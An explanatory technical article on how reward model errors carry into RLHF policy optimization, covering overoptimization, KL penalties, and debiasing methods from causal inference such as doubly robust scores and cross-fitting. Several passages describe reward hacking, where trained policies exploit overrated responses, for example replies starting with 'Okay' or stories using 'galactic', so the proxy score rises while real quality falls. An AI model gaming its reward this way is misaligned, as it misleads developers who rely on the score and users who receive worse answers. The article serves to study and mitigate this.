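# Keeping Reward Model Errors from Compounding in Policy Optimization

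## How does a reward model error reach the policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first collect pairs of answers, ask annotators which is better, and use those judgments to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer. They then train the language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers that score well. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers now mostly train on the result of that check instead. But Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that preference reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where no such check exists.

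The second stage involves no annotators and trains the policy on the fitted scores as if they were the truth, which statisticians call a *plug-in* approach. Any error in the reward model therefore becomes part of the policy's training objective. The resulting harm depends less on the size of the error than on which responses it affects.

### From comparisons to scores

The data come in pairs because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers Jacob Zuma, and the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. In this pairwise form, the data record only which answer the annotator preferred, without a reason or a grade.

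To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y and y' for the two responses, and r(x,y) for the reward, the unobserved quality of a response. Then

P(y beats y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of winning. A one-point lead raises that probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,winner) − r(x,loser)) over the dataset. The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers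 commonly train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

The formula contains only differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. The fit is also an average over the pairs in the dataset, so the policy that wrote those responses, the *sampling policy*, determines which errors affect the fit. A kind of response that this policy hardly ever writes contributes almost nothing to the loss, so the reward model can be badly wrong about it and still fit the data well.

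### From scores to a policy

A policy π assigns each possible response to a prompt a probability, π(y|x). Simply maximizing the expected score would let it drift anywhere the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, normally the model from which training starts, and maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization. According to Lambert, this penalty was still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

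The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. For a given prompt, let Z be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), and define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Actual training approaches this solution through many small updates and may stop well short of it.

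Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same formula to write the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can then fit the policy to the preference pairs in one stage, with the reward model implicit in the policy.

The solution also shows how an error reaches the policy. Suppose the fitted reward is the true reward plus an error e(x,y). The exponential then factors, so the trained policy is the one a perfect reward model would have produced, multiplied by exp(e(x,y)/β) and rescaled. An error that is the same for every response cancels in the rescaling, just as it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best of several samples, where a reward model that is off by a constant still ranks every sample correctly and does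 no damage. Only variation in the error between responses changes the policy, and β determines how strongly.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.50, B with 0.49 and C with 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so C is a rare and bad response. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a reward of 4.

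This error is small by the usual measure, since the root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy is √(0.01 × 6²) = 0.6. Only about 2 in 100 pairs drawn from that policy contain C, so the reward model would do well on held-out comparisons. Its scores also have a correlation of about 0.5 with the true rewards on reference data. The exact solution gives the following policies.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected score from the reward model | Expected true reward | Expected true reward with a perfect reward model |
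|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| β = 2 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.62 | −1.65 | 0.88 |

True reward peaks at about 0.50 near β = 3.3 and falls as β decreases further. At β = 2, the gain from preferring B to A roughly offsets the loss from the extra probability on C. At β = 1, most of the true reward is gone, and at β = 0.5 the policy answers with C almost nine times in ten. The expected score, which is the only number reported during training, still rises with each of these reductions in β. This pattern, in which further training raises the score while true quality falls, is called *overoptimization*.

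C starts with one fiftieth of the probability of A, yet it comes to dominate as β falls because the multiplier exp(e/β) grows so fast. An overrating of six points multiplies C's weight by about 20 at β = 2, by about 400 at β = 1 and by more than 160,000 at β = 0.5. The reward model doesn't change, but its root-mean-square error on the policy's responses rises from 0.6 before training to 1.4, 2.9 and 5.6 at those three values of β. The 0.6 is accurate only for the policy before training, which nobody will deploy.

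It also matters whether the reward model overrates or underrates a response. If it had underrated C by six points, giving it −8, the error on reference data would again be 0.6. But the policy would only give C slightly less probability than it should, and at β = 1 the true reward would be 0.73, the same to two decimals as with a perfect reward model. Optimization moves probability towards overrated responses and away from underrated ones, so the two kinds of error do not average out.

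*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar three-response example, in which the rare response has a reference probability of 0.02 and scores high because of a spurious feature. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies the general case by deliberately distorting a known reward. If the distorted reward reverses the order of the best responses, results look acceptable at a small KL and then collapse as the KL grows. If it ranks only the top tenth correctly and misgrades the rest, the policy still comes close to the best achievable at moderate KL. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under optimization.

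### Measuring overoptimization

In the example we know the true rewards. In practice someone has to judge the policy's responses repeatedly during training, and human labels at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

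With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so a smaller b delays the decline, and b shrank as the proxy grew. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

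Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly for noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it keeps rising. Since this noise can't produce a fall in true reward, they attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens, as response C illustrates. The fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work in which imperfect rewards lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on how the errors are distributed.

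They also varied the KL penalty. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting policy, much as if they had stopped training sooner. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings. DPO is also prone to overoptimization, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to DPO-type methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

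The gold design uses a model in place of human judges, so it doesn't measure any gap between the model's labels and what people actually want. Its inventors acknowledged this weakness. Some recent work uses larger versions of the same design, and some fits reward models to real human preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took the first route, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the amount of optimization that gave the highest gold score. The gain at that point grew only in line with √log(M), where M is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in comparisons across their range raises √log(M) by about 40 percent. The pattern held both for best-of-n and for reweighting sampled responses by exp(reward/β), the exact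 solution derived above. Their theory suggests letting the KL budget grow with log(M), since a budget too large for the data risks overoptimization. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so the result describes the ideal optimum rather than what a particular training run will reach.

The clearest recent measurement with human preferences comes from Baldo and colleagues, who trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on counselling and creative writing, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward model. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the creative writing model on readers' preferences between stories. They used external benchmarks as a proxy for true quality. In counselling, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from a peak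 of 58.9 to 54.8.

By then, the policies seem to have been behaving much like response C. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and nearly every story, whatever the prompt, contained the word "galactic". Opening with "Okay" does no harm in a single reply, so an annotator comparing two replies has little reason to object. The problem is visible only across many replies. The benchmarks are also imperfect measures of quality, but it is hard to argue that the stories improved when nearly all of them used the same word.

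Replacing the fitted reward model with an AI judge does not remove the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, using a weaker judge model to check each response against a written list of criteria. At intervals, a stronger judge graded the same policy on a separate benchmark. The weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A judge that is too generous by a fixed amount, which is a harmless error, could not produce this divergence, so Yang and colleagues treat growth in the gap between the scores, rather than its size at any one moment, as the sign of trouble.

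One remedy is to collect labels on the new policy's responses and refit the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in a small gold-model experiment. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL passed about 200. Later rounds avoided that collapse, most reliably when the reward model was refitted on all the labels so far and the policy restarted from its original state. However, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Baldo and colleagues also retrained their reward model on the bad behaviors they had found, and the policy still overoptimized.

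Stopping early is cheaper, but it gives up much of what training could achieve. In the three-response example, the best choice of β yields a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a perfect reward model at β = 0.5. Developers can also lower the score where several reward models disagree, which changes the number the policy is trained on. More labels, a heavier penalty and earlier stopping don't change the plug-in step, in which the second stage treats each estimated reward as if it were correct. Some error will always remain in those estimates, so the question is whether the second stage can use them in a way that makes its result less sensitive to that error.

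## How does causal inference limit the effect of first-stage errors?

Medical statisticians and economists faced this kind of two-stage problem long before language models existed. They usually want a single number, called the *target*, such as the average effect of a drug. To compute it, they first have to estimate something more complicated, such as how well each kind of patient does with the drug. They call this intermediate quantity a *nuisance* because they need it only to compute the target. The nuisance estimate will contain errors, so they change the second stage to make small errors nearly cancel in the final answer.

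### A treatment example

Suppose a hospital has given a new treatment to some of its patients and wants to know how well patients would do on average if it treated everyone. It records each patient's characteristics X, such as age and test results; a treatment indicator T, which is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest; and an outcome Y, a recovery score from 0 to 10. The average score of the treated patients may be too high, since doctors may have preferred to treat healthier people.

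The calculation involves two nuisances. The *outcome model* m(X) is the average score that patients with characteristics X reach when treated. The treatment probability e(X) is the chance that doctors treat such a patient. (In the previous section, e stood for the reward model's error.) If X includes everything that affects both the doctors' decision and the recovery, the target is E[m(X)], the average of m over all patients, treated or not.

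In RLHF, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the response to the treatment, the reward model to m and the sampling policy to e.

The plug-in approach fits an estimate m̂ and averages its predictions. The average error of m̂, E[m̂(X) − m(X)], carries over in full to the estimate of the target. If m̂ is 0.2 too high for every patient, the final estimate is also 0.2 too high, and averaging over more patients doesn't help. Flexible machine-learning models tend to have errors that don't average out, because they smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error in the target estimate *regularization bias*.

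The hospital could also ignore m and use only the treatment probabilities. If one kind of patient had a 1 in 4 chance of treatment, each treated patient of that kind counts four times. The estimate is then the average of TY/ê(X), which is affected by errors in ê instead of errors in m.

The *doubly robust* score combines the two:

m̂(X) + T(Y − m̂(X))/ê(X).

The estimator starts with the model's prediction for every patient. For each treated patient, whose outcome the hospital knows, it adds the actual outcome minus the prediction, scaled up so that treated patients also represent similar untreated patients.

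To find the bias, consider patients with the same X. A fraction e of them received the treatment, and their outcomes average m, so the correction term averages e(m − m̂)/ê. Adding m̂ and subtracting the true value m leaves (m̂ − m) − (e/ê)(m̂ − m). Averaged over all patients, the bias is therefore

E[(m̂ − m)(1 − e/ê)].

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either m̂ or ê is correct, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

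In one example, 1,000 patients have identical characteristics. Half received the treatment, and their scores average 6. The outcome model predicts 6.2, and ê is 0.55 instead of 0.5, which is 10 percent too high. The 500 treated patients score 0.2 below the prediction on average. Dividing their total shortfall by 0.55, and then by all 1,000 patients, gives a correction of −0.182. The corrected estimate is 6.018, so the error is about 0.018 instead of 0.2. The table shows this case and several others.

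| Outcome model m̂ | Treatment probability ê | Error of plug-in | Error of weighting alone | Error of doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too high | correct | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| correct | 10% too high | 0 | −0.545 | 0 |
| 0.2 too high | 10% too high | 0.200 | −0.545 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 too high | 5% too high | 0.100 | −0.286 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 too high | half the true value | 0.200 | 6.000 | −0.200 |

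Between the third and fourth rows, both nuisance errors halve. The plug-in error also halves, but the doubly robust error falls to about a quarter of its previous size. In the last row, the correction overshoots and leaves an error as large as the plug-in's. If ê were even lower, the doubly robust estimate would be worse than the plug-in. Double robustness protects against an error of any size in one nuisance if the other is correct, but the correction can be harmful when both are badly wrong. Because the correction divides by ê, these methods also require overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has a reasonable chance of treatment.

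### Neyman orthogonality

The doubly robust score has a more general property, *Neyman orthogonality*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1959 in work on hypothesis tests. To define it, write the condition that determines the target as

E[ψ(W; θ, η)] = 0,

where W is one patient's data, θ is the target and η stands for all the nuisances. For the doubly robust score, ψ is m(X) + T(Y − m(X))/e(X) − θ. Now hold θ at its true value θ₀ and move the nuisances a fraction r of the way from their true values η₀ to some other values η. The score is Neyman orthogonal if

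d/dr E[ψ(W; θ₀, η₀ + r(η − η₀))] = 0 at r = 0.

A small step away from the true nuisances then has no first-order effect on the condition. The plug-in condition, with ψ = m(X) − θ, lacks this property. If m is off by r·a(X), the expectation of ψ is r·E[a], and its derivative in r is E[a], which need not be zero. If e is also off by r·b(X), the bias formula for the doubly robust score gives r²·E[ab/(e + rb)], whose derivative at r = 0 is zero because of the factor r².

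When the target is the value of θ that minimizes a loss L(θ, η), it is found by setting the derivative of L with respect to θ to zero. Orthogonality then means that the mixed derivative, taken once in θ and once in η, is zero at the true values. If L is plotted as a curve over θ, a small change in the nuisance η may raise or lower the whole curve, but to first order its lowest point stays at the target.

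Double robustness and orthogonality are easy to confuse because the same score often has both. Orthogonality is local, since it concerns only the slope of the expected score at the true nuisances, and it doesn't limit the effect of large errors. Double robustness holds for errors of any size, as long as they affect only one of the two nuisances. A smooth doubly robust score is always orthogonal, because changing either nuisance alone doesn't change the expected score, so both slopes are zero.

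The converse is false, as an example from Ahrens and colleagues' introduction can illustrate. Economists studied how the pay for a task on MTurk, an online job platform, affects the time it takes to find a worker. They assumed that the logarithm of the time equals θ times the logarithm of the pay, plus an unknown function of the task description, plus noise. An orthogonal method predicts both logarithms from the description, then estimates θ by regressing the prediction errors for time on those for pay.

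Suppose the prediction of the time is perfect, but the prediction of the pay is off by b. Let V be the variance of the pay that the description cannot explain. The method then returns θ·V/(V + E[b²]) instead of θ. With V = 1 and b = 0.1, the estimate is about 1 percent too small. With b = 1, it is half of θ, even though the prediction of the time is perfect. The method is orthogonal but not doubly robust. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019) describes orthogonality as the weaker condition.

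The analyst can make many plug-in conditions orthogonal in the same way as in the treatment example, by adding the nuisance's prediction error multiplied by a weight that reflects how strongly the target depends on the nuisance at that point. In the hospital example, the weight is 1/e(X) for treated patients. The weight is usually unknown, so the analyst must estimate it as a second nuisance. The method still helps because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two estimation errors.

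### Cross-fitting and the n^(−1/4) rate

Orthogonality doesn't help if the outcome model has overfitted. If the model has memorized the score of every treated patient, its prediction errors on those patients are all zero. The correction term is then zero too, and the doubly robust estimate equals the plug-in estimate. The correction must therefore use prediction errors on patients the model was not trained on.

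In *cross-fitting*, the analyst divides the patients into several groups, fits m̂ and ê on all groups but one, and computes the scores for the group left out. The analyst repeats this for each group and then averages all the scores. This uses every patient in both stages without scoring any patient with a model fitted to that patient's own data.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, combined orthogonality with cross-fitting into a general method. In one simulation, they constructed a nuisance estimate that absorbs a tiny fraction of the noise in each observation. It is excellent by the usual measure, because its error shrinks almost as fast as that of a simple average. Without sample splitting, the resulting estimate of the target was still clearly biased, and two-way cross-fitting removed the bias.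 In a separate simulation with random forests, a common machine-learning method, the plug-in estimate was far from the true value, while the orthogonal estimate centred on it.

They found that four or five groups usually worked better than two, because each model then trains on more data. The estimate also depends somewhat on the random division, so they recommend repeating the procedure with several divisions and reporting the median.

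The doubly robust bias is at most a constant times the product of the root-mean-square errors of the nuisance estimates m̂ and ê. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of patients, the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). It then becomes negligible beside the sampling error of an average over n patients, which shrinks like n^(−1/2) even with perfect nuisances.

With 10,000 patients, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. Nuisance errors of about 0.1 therefore leave a bias of about 0.01, which is comparable to the sampling error. The plug-in bias would be about 0.1. An n^(−1/4) rate is a modest requirement, since halving the error at that rate takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for a simple average. Many machine-learning methods reach it under suitable assumptions.

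Only the product of the two errors matters, so a very accurate ê can make up for an m̂ that converges slowly. In a randomized trial, the hospital knows e exactly, and Chernozhukov and colleagues show that m̂ then only has to converge to the truth, however slowly. A developer who samples responses from a known model is in a similar position, although preference pairs need their own version of the score.

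These guarantees rest on hard-to-check assumptions about the nuisance estimates. Ahrens and colleagues warn that standard machine-learning software may not reach the required convergence rates without special tuning. When they applied the method to the MTurk data with several reasonable learning algorithms, the estimates differed enough to change the economic conclusion. Orthogonality reduces the effect of first-stage errors, but analysts still need a good first-stage fit.

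### From a number to a policy

RLHF produces a policy instead of a single estimate, and the hospital must do the same if it wants a rule for whom to treat. Let π(X) be 1 if the rule treats patients with characteristics X and 0 otherwise, and let m₁(X) and m₀(X) be their average outcomes with and without treatment. Compared with treating nobody, the rule gains E[π(X)(m₁(X) − m₀(X))]. Its *regret* is the best available rule's gain minus its own.

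As in RLHF, optimizing against the model's estimates favours whatever the model overrates. Suppose that for one group the treatment lowers the score by 0.1, but the model overrates the treated outcome by 0.2 and predicts the untreated outcome correctly. The plug-in estimate of the benefit is +0.1, so the rule treats the whole group and lowers each patient's score by 0.1. With the doubly robust correction and an ê that is 10 percent too high, the estimated benefit is −0.1 + 0.018 = −0.082. Given enough patients to average out the noise, the hospital would correctly leave this group untreated.

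Foster and Syrgkanis developed a general theory for this kind of problem. Their learner splits the data in two, estimates the nuisance g on one half, and uses the other half to choose a θ that makes the loss L(θ, ĝ) small. θ can be a number, a treatment rule or a neural network, for example. They measure success by the excess loss at the *true* nuisance g₀, which for a treatment rule is the regret. We write ε for the error of ĝ. The second-stage error is the excess loss that would remain if ĝ were the true nuisance, for example because the second half of the data is finite.

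Their first theorem applies when the loss is orthogonal, smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola as predictions move away from the best ones. Then

excess loss ≤ C₁ · (second-stage error) + C₂ · ε⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the curvature and smoothness. The fourth power comes from squaring twice. Orthogonality means that a nuisance error of ε moves the minimum by only about ε². A loss that is shaped like a parabola near its minimum then rises by about the square of that distance, which is ε⁴.

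Without orthogonality, the minimum would move by about ε and the loss would rise by about ε², so curvature alone gives some protection. In *Orthogonal Statistical Learning with Self-Concordant Loss*, Liu, Cinelli and Harchaoui (2022) prove bounds for both cases under a weaker curvature assumption. The bounds are alike except that the one for ordinary losses has ε² where the one for orthogonal losses has ε⁴.

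The second theorem drops strong convexity. The hospital needs this version, because the gain from a rule is simply a sum over the patients it treats and has no curvature. Two very different rules can have almost the same value, so the learned rule may be nowhere near the best one, and insensitivity at the best rule alone is no longer enough. Foster and Syrgkanis therefore require *universal orthogonality*, in which the mixed derivative vanishes at every θ that the learner might choose. With this condition and some smoothness,

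excess loss ≤ (second-stage error) + B · ε²,

where B is a constant that measures how sharply the loss can bend as the nuisance changes.

The proof is short enough to sketch. Let π̂ be the learned rule, π* the best rule, and Δ(π) = L(π, g₀) − L(π, ĝ) the mistake that the estimated nuisance causes in the loss of a rule π. The regret can be rewritten as

[L(π̂, ĝ) − L(π*, ĝ)] + [Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*)].

The first bracket is the second-stage error. Universal orthogonality makes the first-order part of Δ the same for every rule, so that part cancels in the second bracket and only terms of order ε² remain. Similarly, in the previous section, a reward error that was the same for every response left the policy unchanged.

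Ignoring constants and the second-stage error, the contribution of a nuisance error ε is as follows.

| Type of loss | Plug-in | Orthogonal | Plug-in at ε = 0.1 | Orthogonal at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | ε² | ε⁴ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| No curvature | ε | ε² (if universally orthogonal) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

### Why the doubly robust loss qualifies

For a treatment rule, the doubly robust score has to estimate the benefit of treatment, so it corrects both outcome models:

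Γ̂ = m̂₁ − m̂₀ + T(Y − m̂₁)/ê − (1 − T)(Y − m̂₀)/(1 − ê).

The estimated gain from a rule π is the average of π(X)Γ̂, and the loss is its negative. Repeating the earlier calculation for patients with given X, the bias of Γ̂ is

(m̂₁ − m₁)(1 − e/ê) − (m̂₀ − m₀)(1 − (1 − e)/(1 − ê)).

Each term is again an outcome error multiplied by an error in the treatment probability. If both nuisances move a fraction r away from the truth, the bias at every X is of order r². The bias in a rule's gain is the average of this bias over the patients the rule treats, so it is also of order r². The first-order effect is therefore zero for every rule, which makes the loss universally orthogonal.

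The argument works because the errors cancel separately for each kind of patient. If the hospital instead subtracted one constant from all its predictions to make them right on average, it would get the correct value for treating everyone. But if the original predictions were too high for half the patients and too low for the other half, a rule that treated only the first half would still look better than it is. So a correction that is adequate for evaluating a fixed policy may fail once someone optimizes a policy against it.

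### Learning treatment rules from data

*Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) applies this to treatment rules. The hospital specifies a class of acceptable rules, such as short decision trees that staff can follow by hand. It computes a cross-fitted doubly robust score Γ̂ for each patient and picks the rule in the class that maximizes the average of (2π(X) − 1)Γ̂, where π(X) is 1 if the rule treats the patient and 0 otherwise. This average adds the scores of the patients the rule treats and subtracts the scores of the others. Maximizing it is equivalent to training a classifier on weighted examples, where the sign of Γ̂ is the patient's label (treat or don't treat) and its size is the weight.

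Athey and Wager prove that the regret is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the *VC dimension* of the class. This measure of complexity is the largest number of patients that the rules in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. Each extra level of a decision tree roughly doubles d, so the hospital needs about twice as many patients to keep the same guarantee.

The nuisance errors do not appear in the leading term if their product shrinks fast enough. The standard case is again n^(−1/4) for each, which agrees with the second theorem, since squaring n^(−1/4) gives n^(−1/2). So the hospital can find a nearly optimal rule at the n^(−1/2) rate even though its estimates of individual benefits improve much more slowly. Kitagawa and Tetenov had earlier obtained the √(d/n) rate by weighting alone, but only for known treatment probabilities. Athey and Wager note that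 the guaranteed rate for weighting is generally slower when the hospital has to estimate those probabilities.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) groups the main conditions for this result into three: identification (the data determine the treatment effect), a limit on the complexity of the rules, and bounded weights (a general form of overlap). The theorem also applies to large samples, without specifying how large, and assumes that the hospital finds the exact maximum. That search can be difficult, and Athey and Wager caution that their theorem doesn't cover faster approximate methods.

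*Wasserstein Policy Learning for Distributional Outcomes* (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to more than two treatments and to outcomes that are whole distributions, such as a patient's glucose levels over a day. Its doubly robust method has regret of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is now a version of the VC dimension for several treatments. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this dependence in the worst case. Debiasing can remove the first-order effect of nuisance errors, but not the regret that comes from searching through a large class of policies.

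Other objectives lack the derivative that the definition of orthogonality requires. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study ordered outcomes with no natural numerical scale, such as poor, fair and good. They want to know how likely a treatment is to move a patient to a better category. Nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment, so this probability can't be determined from the data. They instead compute upper and lower bounds on it and choose the treatment rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

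The bounds are maxima and minima of several estimated quantities, and a maximum has a kink where two of those quantities tie for largest. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation and make the approximation orthogonal. A sharper approximation is closer to the original objective, but it can magnify the second-order error that remains after orthogonalization. They have to balance these two effects, and even when ε² is small, the constant multiplying it may be large.

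### Debiasing the policy itself

In all these methods, the analyst corrects the estimated *value* of each policy and then searches for the policy with the highest value. The search can add error, and the bound on that error grows with the complexity of the policy class. The bound is acceptable for a short decision tree, but a language model can represent such a wide range of policies that a bound of this form guarantees little.

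Bibaut, Zenati and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Natural Policy Gradients*, propose to debias the learned policy as well. Their setting has a fixed number K of possible actions, a known or estimated policy that chose the recorded actions, and an objective that adds λ times the policy's entropy to its expected reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, so the bonus discourages it from committing to a single one. The procedure uses three separate parts of the data:

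1. On the first part, it fits an initial policy by maximizing the estimated objective.
2. On the second part, it estimates the direction in which the objective rises fastest from that policy. Following this direction step by step traces out a path of policies.
3. On the third part, it estimates the objective along the path and stops where it is highest.

If the class contains every possible policy, moving in this direction raises or lowers each action's log-probability according to how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average, after an adjustment for entropy. The policy stops changing when every action's probability is proportional to exp(reward/λ), which is the exponential solution from the previous section with a uniform reference policy.

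The third step searches over one number, the distance along the path, instead of the whole policy class, so it adds an error of only about n^(−1/2). The rest of the regret bound consists of products of two errors, the error in estimating the direction of improvement and the final policy's distance from the best one. If these products also shrink like n^(−1/2), so does the regret, even for policy classes too complex for the classical theory. The complexity of the class affects the bound only in combination with the error in learning how actions lead to rewards, so the analyst can use a more complex policy class when rewards are easy to learn.

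Bibaut and colleagues present a theorem but no experiments, and some of the theorem's conditions fit language models poorly. The policy class must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its policies, and a neural network of fixed size does not guarantee this. The theorem bounds regret on the objective with the entropy bonus, and regret on reward alone can be larger by up to λ·log K. With K = 10 actions and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.23 when rewards range from 0 to 1. If each action is a 200-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log K exceeds 2,000, and the bound on plain reward is useless unless λ is tiny. The theorem would then be informative only for a developer who wants to maximize the regularized objective itself.

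## How much does reward error cost without a correction?

Correcting the reward model is worthwhile only if the plug-in policy has high regret without the correction, and that depends on the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the guaranteed regret grows in proportion to the reward model's error, as it did for the hospital's treatment rules. With a penalty, and errors that are small compared with β, it grows only with roughly the square of the error, though an error on one rare response can break that condition.

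Let r be the true reward, r̂ the fitted reward, and δ = r̂ − r the error, which the first section called e. Let π̂ be the plug-in policy, trained on r̂, and π* the best policy for r. The formulas below give the regret for a single prompt, and averaging them over prompts gives the total regret.

### Without a KL penalty

If only the expected reward matters, the regret is E_π*[r] − E_π̂[r], where the subscript names the policy that writes the responses. Replacing r with r̂ − δ in both terms gives

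regret = (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[δ] − E_π*[δ].

The bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest score that any policy can get from the reward model. Therefore

regret ≤ E_π̂[δ] − E_π*[δ].

The regret is at most the reward model's average overrating of the learned policy's responses minus its average overrating of the best policy's responses. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the regret is at most 2ε, so the bound is first-order in the error.

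For example, take two responses with true rewards of 1 and 0.85. The reward model underrates the better one by 0.1 and overrates the other by 0.1, so their scores are 0.90 and 0.95. The policy picks the worse response and loses 0.15 in true reward, close to the limit of 0.2. Halving both errors would restore the correct order and remove the regret. But the halved errors would still reverse the order of two responses only 0.075 apart, so the worst case shrinks only in proportion to the error.

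Because training favours overrated responses, the learned policy's error term is usually the larger one. In the three-response example, a policy trained without a penalty always answers with C. It earns 3 points less true reward than it would with B, which is within the bound of 6.

### With a KL penalty

Now the developer maximizes J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref). The derivation of the exponential solution showed that J(π) equals β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The best policy attains β · log Z, so for any other policy

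regret = β · KL(π̂, π*).

This identity is exact. Liu (2026) states it in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* for multi-step tasks, where the KL divergence compares whole sequences of states and actions.

To bring in the reward error, recall that the learned policy is π* multiplied by exp(δ/β) and rescaled. The logarithm of π̂/π* is therefore δ/β − log E_π*[exp(δ/β)]. Averaging this over π̂ and multiplying by β gives

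regret = E_π̂[δ] − β · log E_π*[exp(δ/β)].

Let μ and Var(δ) be the mean and variance of the error under the best policy. When δ is small compared with β, the first term is approximately μ + Var(δ)/β and the second is approximately μ + Var(δ)/(2β). Subtracting leaves

regret ≈ Var(δ)/(2β).

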